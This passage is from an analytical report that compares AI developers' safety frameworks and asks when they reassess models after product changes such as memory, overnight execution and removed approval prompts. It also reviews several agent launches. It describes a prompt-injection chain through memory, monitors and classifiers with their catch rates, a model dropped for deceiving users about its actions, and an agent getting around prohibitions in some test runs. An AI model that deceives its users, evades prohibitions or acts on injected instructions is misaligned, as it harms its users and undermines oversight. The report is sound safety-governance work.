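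Meta also promises to update a report promptly after any change in circumstances that materially alters the earlier assessment. One of its examples is deploying a model with more affordances than before. This clause doesn't depend on capability, so it could cover background execution or a looser permission default. However, Meta illustrates it with a much bigger change, the move from a closed deployment to an open release.

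Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has one sentence on the subject, which commits Amazon to re-evaluating deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" means that a possible improvement is enough to require re-evaluation. But "underlying" suggests that Amazon has the model itself in mind. Adding a web tool could be a major update to an assistant without changing the model's underlying capabilities, so it might not require re-evaluation.

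xAI's wording is closer to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Between its yearly assessments, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations after an updated model, a serious incident, or a material increase in risk from the model's use or its "integrations into xAI's systems". OpenAI uses almost the same phrase about integrations, but as an example of something that could oblige it to update a report. At xAI, the same event makes a smaller evaluation optional.

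The resemblance probably comes from the EU Code. In the passage that METR quotes, the Code calls for lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", which companies can define by time, training compute, user access or affordances, among other things. A company could decide in advance that any new affordance, such as running while the user is away, triggers a test. xAI instead refers to a material increase in risk, so someone has to suspect the increase before testing.

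### Autonomy as a risk score

NVIDIA reviews products as well as models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes a preliminary assessment that scores a product from 1 to 5 on each of three factors: what it can do, where customers will use it and how independently it acts. The highest of these becomes the overall score. An autonomous agent scores 4 with human oversight and 5 if it acts without user approval.

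The score determines who must approve the product. At a score of 4, the head of the business unit must approve it after a detailed risk assessment. At 5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve it. NVIDIA repeats its assessments if, for example, someone significantly modifies a component or operating conditions change. If the score goes up, the stricter approval rules apply before the new version is released.

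Removing an approval prompt could therefore be enough to send a product to the committee, even if the product became no better at any task. The rule would make less difference to a frontier model, because NVIDIA already gives a score of 5 to any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities. NVIDIA wasn't developing frontier models when it published the document.

The detailed assessment can also register a change in oversight. Simkin and colleagues score each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

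Risk = likelihood × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher numbers are worse, so a fault that is hard to detect gets a higher detectability score. In an invented example, a coding agent might delete the wrong files. With a person watching, the team might choose 2 for likelihood, 2 for duration because the loss is permanent, 1 for speed, 0.5 for detectability and 1 for predictability. The result is 2 × (2 + 1) × (0.5 + 1) = 9. If the agent then works overnight without approval, the team might raise likelihood to 3 and detectability to 1, giving 3 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 18. The score doubles although the model is the same, and it depends heavily on the judgement of the engineers who choose the inputs.

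### Triggers based on model scores

Magic, a company that builds coding models, wrote its policy before it had a frontier model. As METR quotes the policy, if a model scores above 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to the policy before substantial further development or public deployment. Magic also promises to test any model that goes beyond the current frontier in coding before releasing it publicly. A scaffold added after release wouldn't clearly meet either condition.

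G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle" but sets no interval. It starts with open-source and in-house benchmarks relevant to a dangerous capability. If its model scores below another organisation's model that is definitely under a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under the threshold too. That presumption is sound only if G42 tests the model in the form users get, because a model that scores lower as a chatbot might catch up once G42 gives it better tools.

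METR's comparison lists no timing rule for Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses. Cohere's framework focuses on different harms, including malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

### Chinese developers

Several leading Chinese developers had no published framework in recent comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR also names 01.AI and MiniMax among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments but hadn't published a framework.

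The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote a framework together. It analyses risk by deployment environment, threat source and the capability that enables harm, according to the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Giving the coding assistant a network connection would change its deployment environment even if its capabilities stayed the same, so this method gives analysts a reason to look at product changes.

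In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the laboratory's risk assessment, about seven months after the first report, citing rapid progress in general capabilities and the spread of agentic AI. The update shows that the laboratory revisits its conclusions, but not that any rule requires it to do so after a product change.

### The twelve frameworks compared

The table gives the rules for assessing a model or product again. The entries for Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere follow METR's comparison.

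| Developer | Event trigger | Calendar trigger | Scaffold or product changes named? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Risk Report every three to six months | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Six-monthly decision on whether to update a Model Report | Yes: "significant new features" | Chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
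| Google DeepMind | A "substantial modification" of a model | None | No | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Microsoft | A material change in a model's risk profile | Six months | Yes: "tooling", in the six-monthly test | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Meta | A new model, a large rise in compute, or a material rise in dangerous capabilities | None | Yes: "new tools, scaffolding, or workflows" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
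| Amazon | A "major" update that could enhance capabilities | None | No | Senior leadership |
| xAI | Optional tests after an updated model, an incident or a rise in risk | One year | Yes: "integrations", but the test is optional | No named officer |
| NVIDIA | A significantly modified component, changed operating conditions or a serious hazard | "Periodically" | Yes: components and operating conditions | Engineers, a business unit leader or a committee, depending on the score |
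| Magic | A high coding score | None | No | Not named in the timing rule |
| Naver | A sixfold rise in performance | Three months | No | Not named in the timing rule |
| G42 | Preliminary tests that can't rule out a dangerous capability | No fixed interval | No | Not named in the timing rule |
| Cohere | None | None | No | No timing rule |

Most of the people in the last column decide whether to release a model or accept its risk. Before that, someone has to decide whether a product change is "material", "major" or "significant" enough to assess. Amazon's senior leaders, for example, review the safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but Amazon doesn't specify who decides whether an update is major. The Future of Life Institute complains that some frameworks don't make clear who decides, and this applies most strongly to the decision about whether to assess a change.

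### Three releases in four months

Suppose that on 1 January the developer of the coding assistant fully assesses its model, finds it below every threshold and publishes whatever its framework requires. It adds memory on 10 February and background execution on 10 April. On 10 June, it changes the default so that the assistant acts without asking. It does no further training.

Anthropic's framework would not require a new review before any of the three releases, because "significantly more capable" refers to a model and the model hasn't changed. The next Risk Report would be due by 1 July and would have to cover the model. But Anthropic could set the coverage date at 1 June and leave the new default to the following report, which would come almost seven months after the release. It could also rely on the capability tests from January.

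The new default could also fall under Anthropic's duty to report "noteworthy" changes to safeguards, but only if the January report had described approval prompts as a safeguard.

OpenAI would have to review memory or background execution before launch if either feature gave the system a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, for example because it was a significant new feature that made the January report "no longer reasonably applicable". A model that came just below High in cybersecurity in January would be more likely to need a review than one far below it.

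OpenAI would probably not review the new default, since the change adds almost nothing to capability. It might if it had already rated the model High and its Safeguards Report relied on human approval. If the model were one of its most capable, OpenAI would also have to decide by 1 July, as it must every six months, whether to update the Model Report, but it could decide not to.

Google DeepMind's framework wouldn't require a review of any of the three releases, because a change in the scaffold alone doesn't clearly count as a "substantial modification" of the model. If the model had already reached a Critical level, Google might review each release, depending on whether it treated the release as another "external deployment".

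Some other developers would have firmer obligations. If Microsoft had trained the model and its framework covered it, a new round of benchmarks would be due by 1 July, three weeks after the last release. Naver would aim to test around 1 April and 1 July under its quarterly goal. NVIDIA would need committee approval before the June release if the assistant had previously scored 4. Meta would have to decide whether memory or background execution materially increased dangerous capabilities. The new default would probably inherit the old rating unless Meta treated it as an added affordance. Amazon would have to decide whether any of the releases was a major update. xAI could wait until the following January.

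Spreading the changes over three releases also makes it easier to miss how they interact. In February, an attacker might plant an instruction in the assistant's memory, but a person would still have to approve any resulting command. From April, the assistant could come across the instruction during an overnight job, but it would stop at the approval prompt. After 10 June, it could carry out the instruction overnight without approval. A team that reviewed only the June release might see a small change to a setting, since the memory and overnight jobs were already there.

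Microsoft's July benchmarks could include all three features, but they would measure the assistant's skill rather than its resistance to planted instructions. NVIDIA's hazard scores could reflect the combined danger if the engineers thought to list it. Meta could update its report if the combination materially altered the earlier assessment, but its presumption for non-material changes has no rule for considering their combined effect.

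## Does testing a model with strong scaffolds cover later product changes?

The best defence of model-level review is that a thorough test also covers the products a company builds later. Suppose that in January testers gave the coding assistant's model a web tool, memory, sub-agents and freedom to act without approval, and it still fell well short of every threshold. Adding the same features to the product in spring shouldn't push the model past any of them. For capability, this argument is sound if the tests were thorough and the margin was wide enough, though developers have published little evidence about the margin. The argument doesn't cover exposure or weakened safeguards.

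### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI designs its tests to approximate everything that the attackers in its threat models could get out of a model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests may include fine-tuning, which attackers could also do. But OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, because scaffolds keep improving. It promises to account for that uncertainty and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but doesn't say how much allowance it will make or when it will reassess.

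Google DeepMind seeks to test models with suitable scaffolding and extra computing power so that it can assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Its margin is the gap between the alert threshold and the Critical level. It also accepts that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative.

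Anthropic used to have the most explicit version. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model passed its full assessment only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group that had no confidential information and built no large custom infrastructure. Staff also had to forecast informally how much better the model would do by the next full round of tests. The main text of version 3.4 has no such clause. Anthropic now promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through evaluations.

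### Testing for scaffolds that nobody has built yet

Testers can't build every scaffold that someone might invent later, but METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines describe a way to account for some of them. Testers give the model the best tools they have, including at least a command line and a way to manage long tasks, and improve the setup on practice tasks. Then they run the real test and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

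METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, a bug in the scaffold might cut off part of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds. Testers repair such failures or count them as successes. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, still count as failures. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and fails another 10 for spurious reasons, its score is 50.

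This method can miss gains from later product changes. The failures that METR calls "real", which testers leave in the score, include some that could be fixed with tools that take a lot of work to build. One of METR's examples is a long task whose current state and lessons don't fit into the text that a model can take in at once. An evaluator with a few weeks may reasonably not try to fix this, but a product team may spend months on it. The coding assistant's memory and sub-agents both address this problem.

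METR also wants evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the performance of real agents with the projection. For the coding assistant, that comparison could mean running January's tests again on June's product. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind commits to such a comparison by a fixed date.

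The guidelines were an early draft. METR called them informed guesses and hadn't yet used them for a full evaluation. It hoped a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, and warned that the result could still be too low or too high.

### How large the margin has to be

For the defence to work, this has to remain true until the next review:

Tested capability + margin > capability with the best later scaffold

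The left side also has to be below the threshold, or the developer has shown only that the model might be dangerous.

In an invented example, the threshold is 70 points on a hacking test. The model scores 50 and the developer adds a margin of 15, so the model passes with a total of 65. But the margin has to cover both what the testers missed and later improvements in scaffolds. If a better team could have scored 55 on the day of the test, and scaffolds then add 2 points a month, the model can reach 65 after five months, which uses up the margin. After a year it can reach 79, which is above the threshold.

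This margin would therefore be enough for a company that retests every quarter, slightly too small for one that waits six months, and far too small for one that waits a year. A company that sets no date for its next test can't know what margin would be enough unless it expects the gains to level off.

Product changes can also raise a model's score suddenly. If the web tool and sub-agents launched together in the first week and added 12 points, the score would jump from 55 to 67. But if January's testers had used equally good versions of both, the score would already have included most of those points. A strong test scaffold is therefore better protection than a wide margin, because the margin depends on a forecast.

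The argument can work well when a model scores far below the threshold. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic kept an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its lighter protections and cited a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who had Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42%, about 1.7 times as high. The threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%, so later tools would have had to add about 28 points to reach it. Claude Opus 4 scored 63% in the same trial, 7 points short, with an uncertainty of 13 points either way. Anthropic gave that model the stronger protections.

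Few researchers have tried to measure how large a margin should be. In an early attempt, METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required the model to act as an agent or answer hard questions. OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

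METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because developers may have optimised their models less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones.

An 8-point gain would fit within the hypothetical 15-point margin, but GPT-6 Astra's 36-point gain at maximum effort in ARC Prize's tests would not. However, a developer that followed its own elicitation clause would have kept the model's reasoning from the start, so the 36-point gain is better evidence of how much a weak test can miss than of how fast strong scaffolds improve.

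### How well developers elicit capabilities

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps. Still, ordinary users could apply both techniques without special tools, so some may have been getting more out of the models than the tests did.

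Anthropic's testing was much more thorough by early 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of autonomous research in which the model had various tools. Staff studied its failures, rewrote the prompts to address them, and experimented with external memory. They ran each test 30 times and usually reported the highest score. An automated check still found problems with grading and submission format that could have affected scores. Anthropic didn't think these problems changed its overall assessment, especially since it no longer relied on the automated tests to rule out the next safety level.

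Other parts of the same card show that elicitation can still fall short. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model was "under-elicited" on a test of whether it could strategically choose how often to take harmful actions, badly enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, another commentary on the card, notes that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task with an experimental scaffold. The task's threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic deserves credit for trying the scaffold before someone else did, but a test can't measure how much margin is left once a model has passed its highest mark.

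Trials with human participants are harder to keep up to date. For one biology trial, Anthropic recruited twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology and gave some of them the model through its ordinary Claude.ai product, with web search and extended thinking. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days. The trial measured how much that version of the product helped, so Anthropic would need another group of experts to find out whether a later version with background agents helped more.

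Small differences in the setup may also matter as much as a new model. In a trial on reconstructing a virus, experts assisted by Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while those assisted by its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.61. Anthropic noted that the earlier group had four days and the later group had three. If one extra day can hide the difference between two models, a developer shouldn't rely on a narrow margin in such a trial.

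### A survey about the next three months

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes an unusually direct attempt to account for later scaffolds. To judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research and development in important fields, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, because the model had passed or nearly passed the limits of most of the automated tests. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months, modest improvements in scaffolding and tooling could let the model replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

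METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

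Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the results towards lower risk. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out.

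Based on its own trials with programmers, METR doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It is especially sceptical that they can judge the most that better elicitation might achieve with a model they have barely used. Staff have to make that forecast at launch, when nobody has used the model for long.

The survey also looked only three months ahead, while Anthropic published its next Risk Report about six months later. Staff said one of Opus 4.6's main weaknesses was that it lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Memory and a connection to the company's documents and chat might supply some of that knowledge, so product changes alone could reduce this weakness. Mowshowitz understood Anthropic to think that, with proper scaffolding, the model might come close to doing a junior engineer's whole job.

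METR (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. By the time METR published its review in May, the public had used the model with far more scaffolds than Anthropic could have tried. But a developer can't have that evidence when it decides whether to launch.

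### What a capability ceiling leaves out

Even a perfect capability test can check only some of the reasons for thinking a product is safe. If OpenAI argues that a misaligned model isn't capable of causing severe harm by itself, strong elicitation can test that claim. But OpenAI may instead rely on "restricted permissions", and a product change that loosened them could invalidate the argument without changing January's test scores.

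Removing a model's refusals helps a test measure capability but makes it less informative about safeguards. Customers use a version that refuses some requests, and the test can't show how often that version gives in to a persistent user or follows an instruction hidden in a web page. The developer has to test those things separately, with the released model in the product people will use.

The defence also stops working once a model crosses a threshold, because there is no longer any margin below it. Astra has already crossed the threshold in cybersecurity, and Anthropic protects its stronger models on the assumption that they could help with biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was also becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research. The defence is therefore most useful for weaker models and covers fewer of the dangerous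 cases as models improve.

### When attackers could build the scaffold themselves

A developer can also argue that a determined attacker would build a scaffold anyway, so its own product adds little to the danger. This argument is strongest when the attackers are skilled hackers. A criminal group with ordinary access to a model could improve a scaffold, as AISI's staff did in two weeks, even if the company never gave its own assistant sub-agents.

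Even then, an attacker who builds a better scaffold has to send every request through the company's servers, where classifiers can block it and monitors can flag the account. If the company loosens a classifier or lets more people use an unfiltered version, it gives the attacker access they could not have gained by building a better scaffold.

The reply is weaker for biological weapons made by novices. Anthropic's threat model there involves individuals or small groups with limited resources, who may not know which biology software to use or how to connect it to a model. A finished product could do both for them. Easier access won't push a model over the threshold if it stays below even with an expert's scaffold, but if the model is already above, a convenient product could increase the number of people able to use the dangerous ability. This gap between experts and novices may shrink as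 coding assistants get better at setting up tools for people who can't do it themselves.

For automated AI research, the developer usually builds the best scaffold. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it expects outsiders to put more effort into most dangerous uses than its testers do, but that it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. If its engineers build a much better research scaffold six months after a test, they may be the first to reach that level of capability with the model.

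The reply fails completely for sabotage by a misaligned model and for accidents such as the deleted jobs in Anthropic's August report, because neither needs an attacker. Prompt injection does involve an attacker, but the attacker uses the victim's scaffold. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page can't give the coding assistant a browser, a memory or permission to run commands overnight, so the attack depends on what the company or the user has already set up.

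## Which agent launches came with a published framework evaluation?

OpenAI has published framework evaluations for several of its agents, usually when an agent launched with a new model. The clearest case is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry when it launched in July 2025. Three months later, OpenAI built the agent into its Atlas browser and referred readers to the July document. In September 2026, it launched "dots", a set of always-on agents, on a model that customers already had. For that launch, OpenAI reviewed the safeguards again but carried over the model's capability ratings.

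Few other agents have such documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only four of 30 widely used agents had their own system card. A missing document doesn't prove that a developer skipped the review.

### Eight launches since February 2025

OpenAI's launches are the most useful to compare because the company released its agent in several forms and documented them differently. For Claude Code, Codex and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google's model for operating a browser), the table relies on Staufer and colleagues, who recorded whether each agent had its own card. The table therefore gives no threshold results for those three.

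| Agent | Launch | New model? | Safety document | Framework result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Yes | Own card, after the first users had access | Evaluated before launch |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Yes | Own card | Not in the index |
| Codex (OpenAI) | May 2025 | Yes | Own card | Not in the index |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Yes | Own card, same day | High in biology and chemistry |
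| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | October 2025 | Yes | Own card | Not in the index |
| Agent mode in Atlas (OpenAI) | October 2025 | None named | None found; the announcement cites the July card | None found |
| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Yes | Card for the GPT-5.6 models, same day | High in cybersecurity, and in biology and chemistry, for the models |
| Dots (OpenAI) | September 2026 | No | Appendix to the model's card, same day | Model's ratings carried over; safeguards reviewed |

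Six of the eight agents launched with a new model. A developer would have had to evaluate those models anyway, so the documents for those launches don't show whether the agent's features alone would have led to a review. The other two, Atlas and dots, are better tests of that.

OpenAI evaluated deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources, under its Preparedness Framework before releasing it to Pro subscribers. It also tested the added risk from web browsing and trained the model to resist malicious instructions in search results. OpenAI used the time before widening access to have people probe the agent further and to run more automated tests.

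With ChatGPT Work, the agent and the model are harder to separate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can act across a user's apps and files and stay with a project for hours. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) reports that the agent can also work on a schedule and use the computer in the background, much like Anthropic's Claude Cowork. On the same day, OpenAI released three new models and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which rates all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

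OpenAI also files these documents by model. In late 2026, all eight entries under "Updates" on its *Deployment safety* page were named after models or updates to models. The evaluation of dots is the twelfth section of GPT-6 Astra's card, where someone looking for the product could easily miss it.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that clicked through websites in a remote browser. It also had a terminal for running code and connectors to services such as Google Drive. It ran on a new model from the same family as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

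OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day, reports the company's decision to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product with that rating for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold, but chose the rating as a precaution because its previous models had already been close. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," it wrote, but it believed that these increases could together take a model over the threshold. Section 3.2 of its framework doesn't require OpenAI to add up small changes, but it did so here across a series of models.

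On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though both it and those models beat the average human score of 40%. On correcting laboratory protocols, it got OpenAI's best result yet but scored below the median expert's score of 42%.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer difference between the agent and o3. The agent performed at about o3's level on tasks where searching and comparing many sources didn't help much, and better on tasks where it did. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten attempts. The sample is small, and the comparison favours the agent because SecureBio picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. But SecureBio also concluded that the agent's ability to combine sources gave it some new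 capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

These results can't show how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the new model, but an apparent change to the product during testing suggests that the scaffold mattered. While SecureBio was running two other sets of questions, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. A team that tested only that version could have concluded that the agent was less capable than the older model.

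OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts a version of the agent without its usual refusals for three to five hours each. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers in neighbouring fields, sometimes cutting days of research to minutes. Beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

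In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the agent performed about as well as o3. Its cybersecurity results were below the High threshold.

### The safeguards for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI treated the agent as High, so its case for release depended on safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on dual-use biology.

Two monitors then checked all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools. A fast classifier flagged biology-related content and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which judged whether the user could safely see the answer. In tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. The reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with a biological threat.

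Outside testers found weaknesses before launch. The UK's AISI identified seven universal attacks (methods that work across many harmful requests), and OpenAI patched all seven. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous material out of the agent. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

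OpenAI then tested whether the protected product helped novices, using people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took quizzes on making two biological agents, once with ordinary search tools and once with ChatGPT agent added. For abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results are reasonable evidence against a large benefit, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

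The Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating and found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it treated the "thinking" version as High in the same domain, "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

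OpenAI later changed the models behind the agent but left the agent's July system card in place. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists GPT-5.1 and several other models as available and still gives a system card as the agent's documentation. A card written for either an agent or its model can therefore go out of date when the other changes.

### Atlas relied on the July card

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Paying users could switch on an agent mode that opened tabs and clicked through sites for them. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this as the agent the company had introduced earlier that year, now faster and working "natively" in the browser, and doesn't name a new model.

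OpenAI warned in its Atlas announcement that prompt injection could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user is logged in. As evidence of its safety work, it cited the ChatGPT agent system card and its red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate card for Atlas. Staufer and colleagues include Atlas among their browser agents but not among the four agents with their own system cards.

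OpenAI did not say why it relied on the July card. The implied reason, that Atlas used the same agent, is fairly convincing for biological weapons. The company had already treated the agent as High and built safeguards for that level, and a browser on the user's own computer would add little to what the agent could find out about pathogens. Under section 3.2, OpenAI could reasonably have decided that its existing reports still applied.

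The argument is weaker for security, because Atlas let the agent act inside a browser where people were logged in to their accounts, and let it use their browsing history. In one test in July, the model alone had resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak sensitive information, though the product had other defences.

OpenAI recognised the new exposure and limited what the agent could do. It couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other apps, and it paused on some sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it without being logged in. The announcement lists these measures but gives no test results for them. OpenAI may well have tested them internally, but readers had to judge the browser from tests of a different product. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas.

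### Dots and the same model in two scaffolds

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing the model behind them, GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and handles recurring work, often by handing parts of it to sub-agents. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that dots can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, work directly on the owner's laptop. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, but during that time it can only read from connected apps.

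The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Executives stressed that dots would use the better-behaved GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

For its appendix on dots, OpenAI tested Astra in both the Codex scaffold and the new one, which nearly isolates the effect of the product change. In simulated workplaces chosen to provoke bad behaviour, the rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% with dots, slightly lower than with Codex. The comparison is imperfect because dots had their own policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and their scaffold gave that policy higher priority than Codex gave its own.

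OpenAI also tested whether more time changed Astra's behavior. It gave the model a simulated clock and a stated time limit of four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours or a year for a task. When a warning prohibited an action, Astra tried to get around the warning in 17.2% of runs with four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a year. OpenAI cautions that the one-year rate may be lower only because Astra engaged less with the task.

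A long series of tasks made more difference than a long deadline. In another test, a dot completed one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, while the limits on its actions kept changing. The user often didn't announce these changes, so the dot had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. Evaluators flagged 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI saw no severe breaches.

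That is one of the few published measurements of how a persistent agent's behaviour changes as its work accumulates. A single-task test would have missed the effect. OpenAI's longer test had twelve tasks, but a customer might give a dot hundreds over several months, and the results don't show whether the rate keeps rising or levels off.

The security tests went well on the whole. Dots resisted all 16,600 attack emails in one automated test. Human testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, so OpenAI changed its confirmation policy. OpenAI was still addressing some known weaknesses at launch. It judged them acceptable because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

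The framework part of the appendix is much shorter. OpenAI states that dots run on Astra, which it treats as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, and refers readers to the tests in the main card. It reports no new capability results for dots. Because Astra was still below Critical in biology, it would have been useful to know whether sub-agents and longer working times brought the system closer to that level. The appendix also gives no separate finding on AI self-improvement, although teams of agents that work around the clock might help with research.

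OpenAI reviewed the safeguards more thoroughly. It extended its misalignment monitoring to dots and checked that its misuse filters worked about as well there as in Codex. The filters blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack simulation in both. For high-risk hacking activity, they blocked 87.5% with dots and 85% with Codex. An internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch.

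This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's framework process can cover a product built on an existing model, though OpenAI may have done the review voluntarily.

### Memory, connectors, schedules and permissions

Some of the most important changes to OpenAI's agents, including their use of memory, came gradually. In July 2025, the company turned off memory for ChatGPT agent so that attackers couldn't trick the agent into revealing stored information, but said it might revisit the decision. By October, Atlas had ChatGPT's memory and could remember details from the sites a user visited, though the announcement doesn't make clear how much of this information agent mode could use. By September 2026, dots were learning their owners' preferences and carrying context from ChatGPT into Slack.

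Supervision also changed. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. That would make little sense for an agent meant to work while its owner is away. With dots, a second model reviews actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent.

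OpenAI tested the second model on 180 disallowed actions, which it created by editing records from its employees' own dots. The reviewer performed well overall but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. OpenAI designed the test to be difficult, so the results don't show how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

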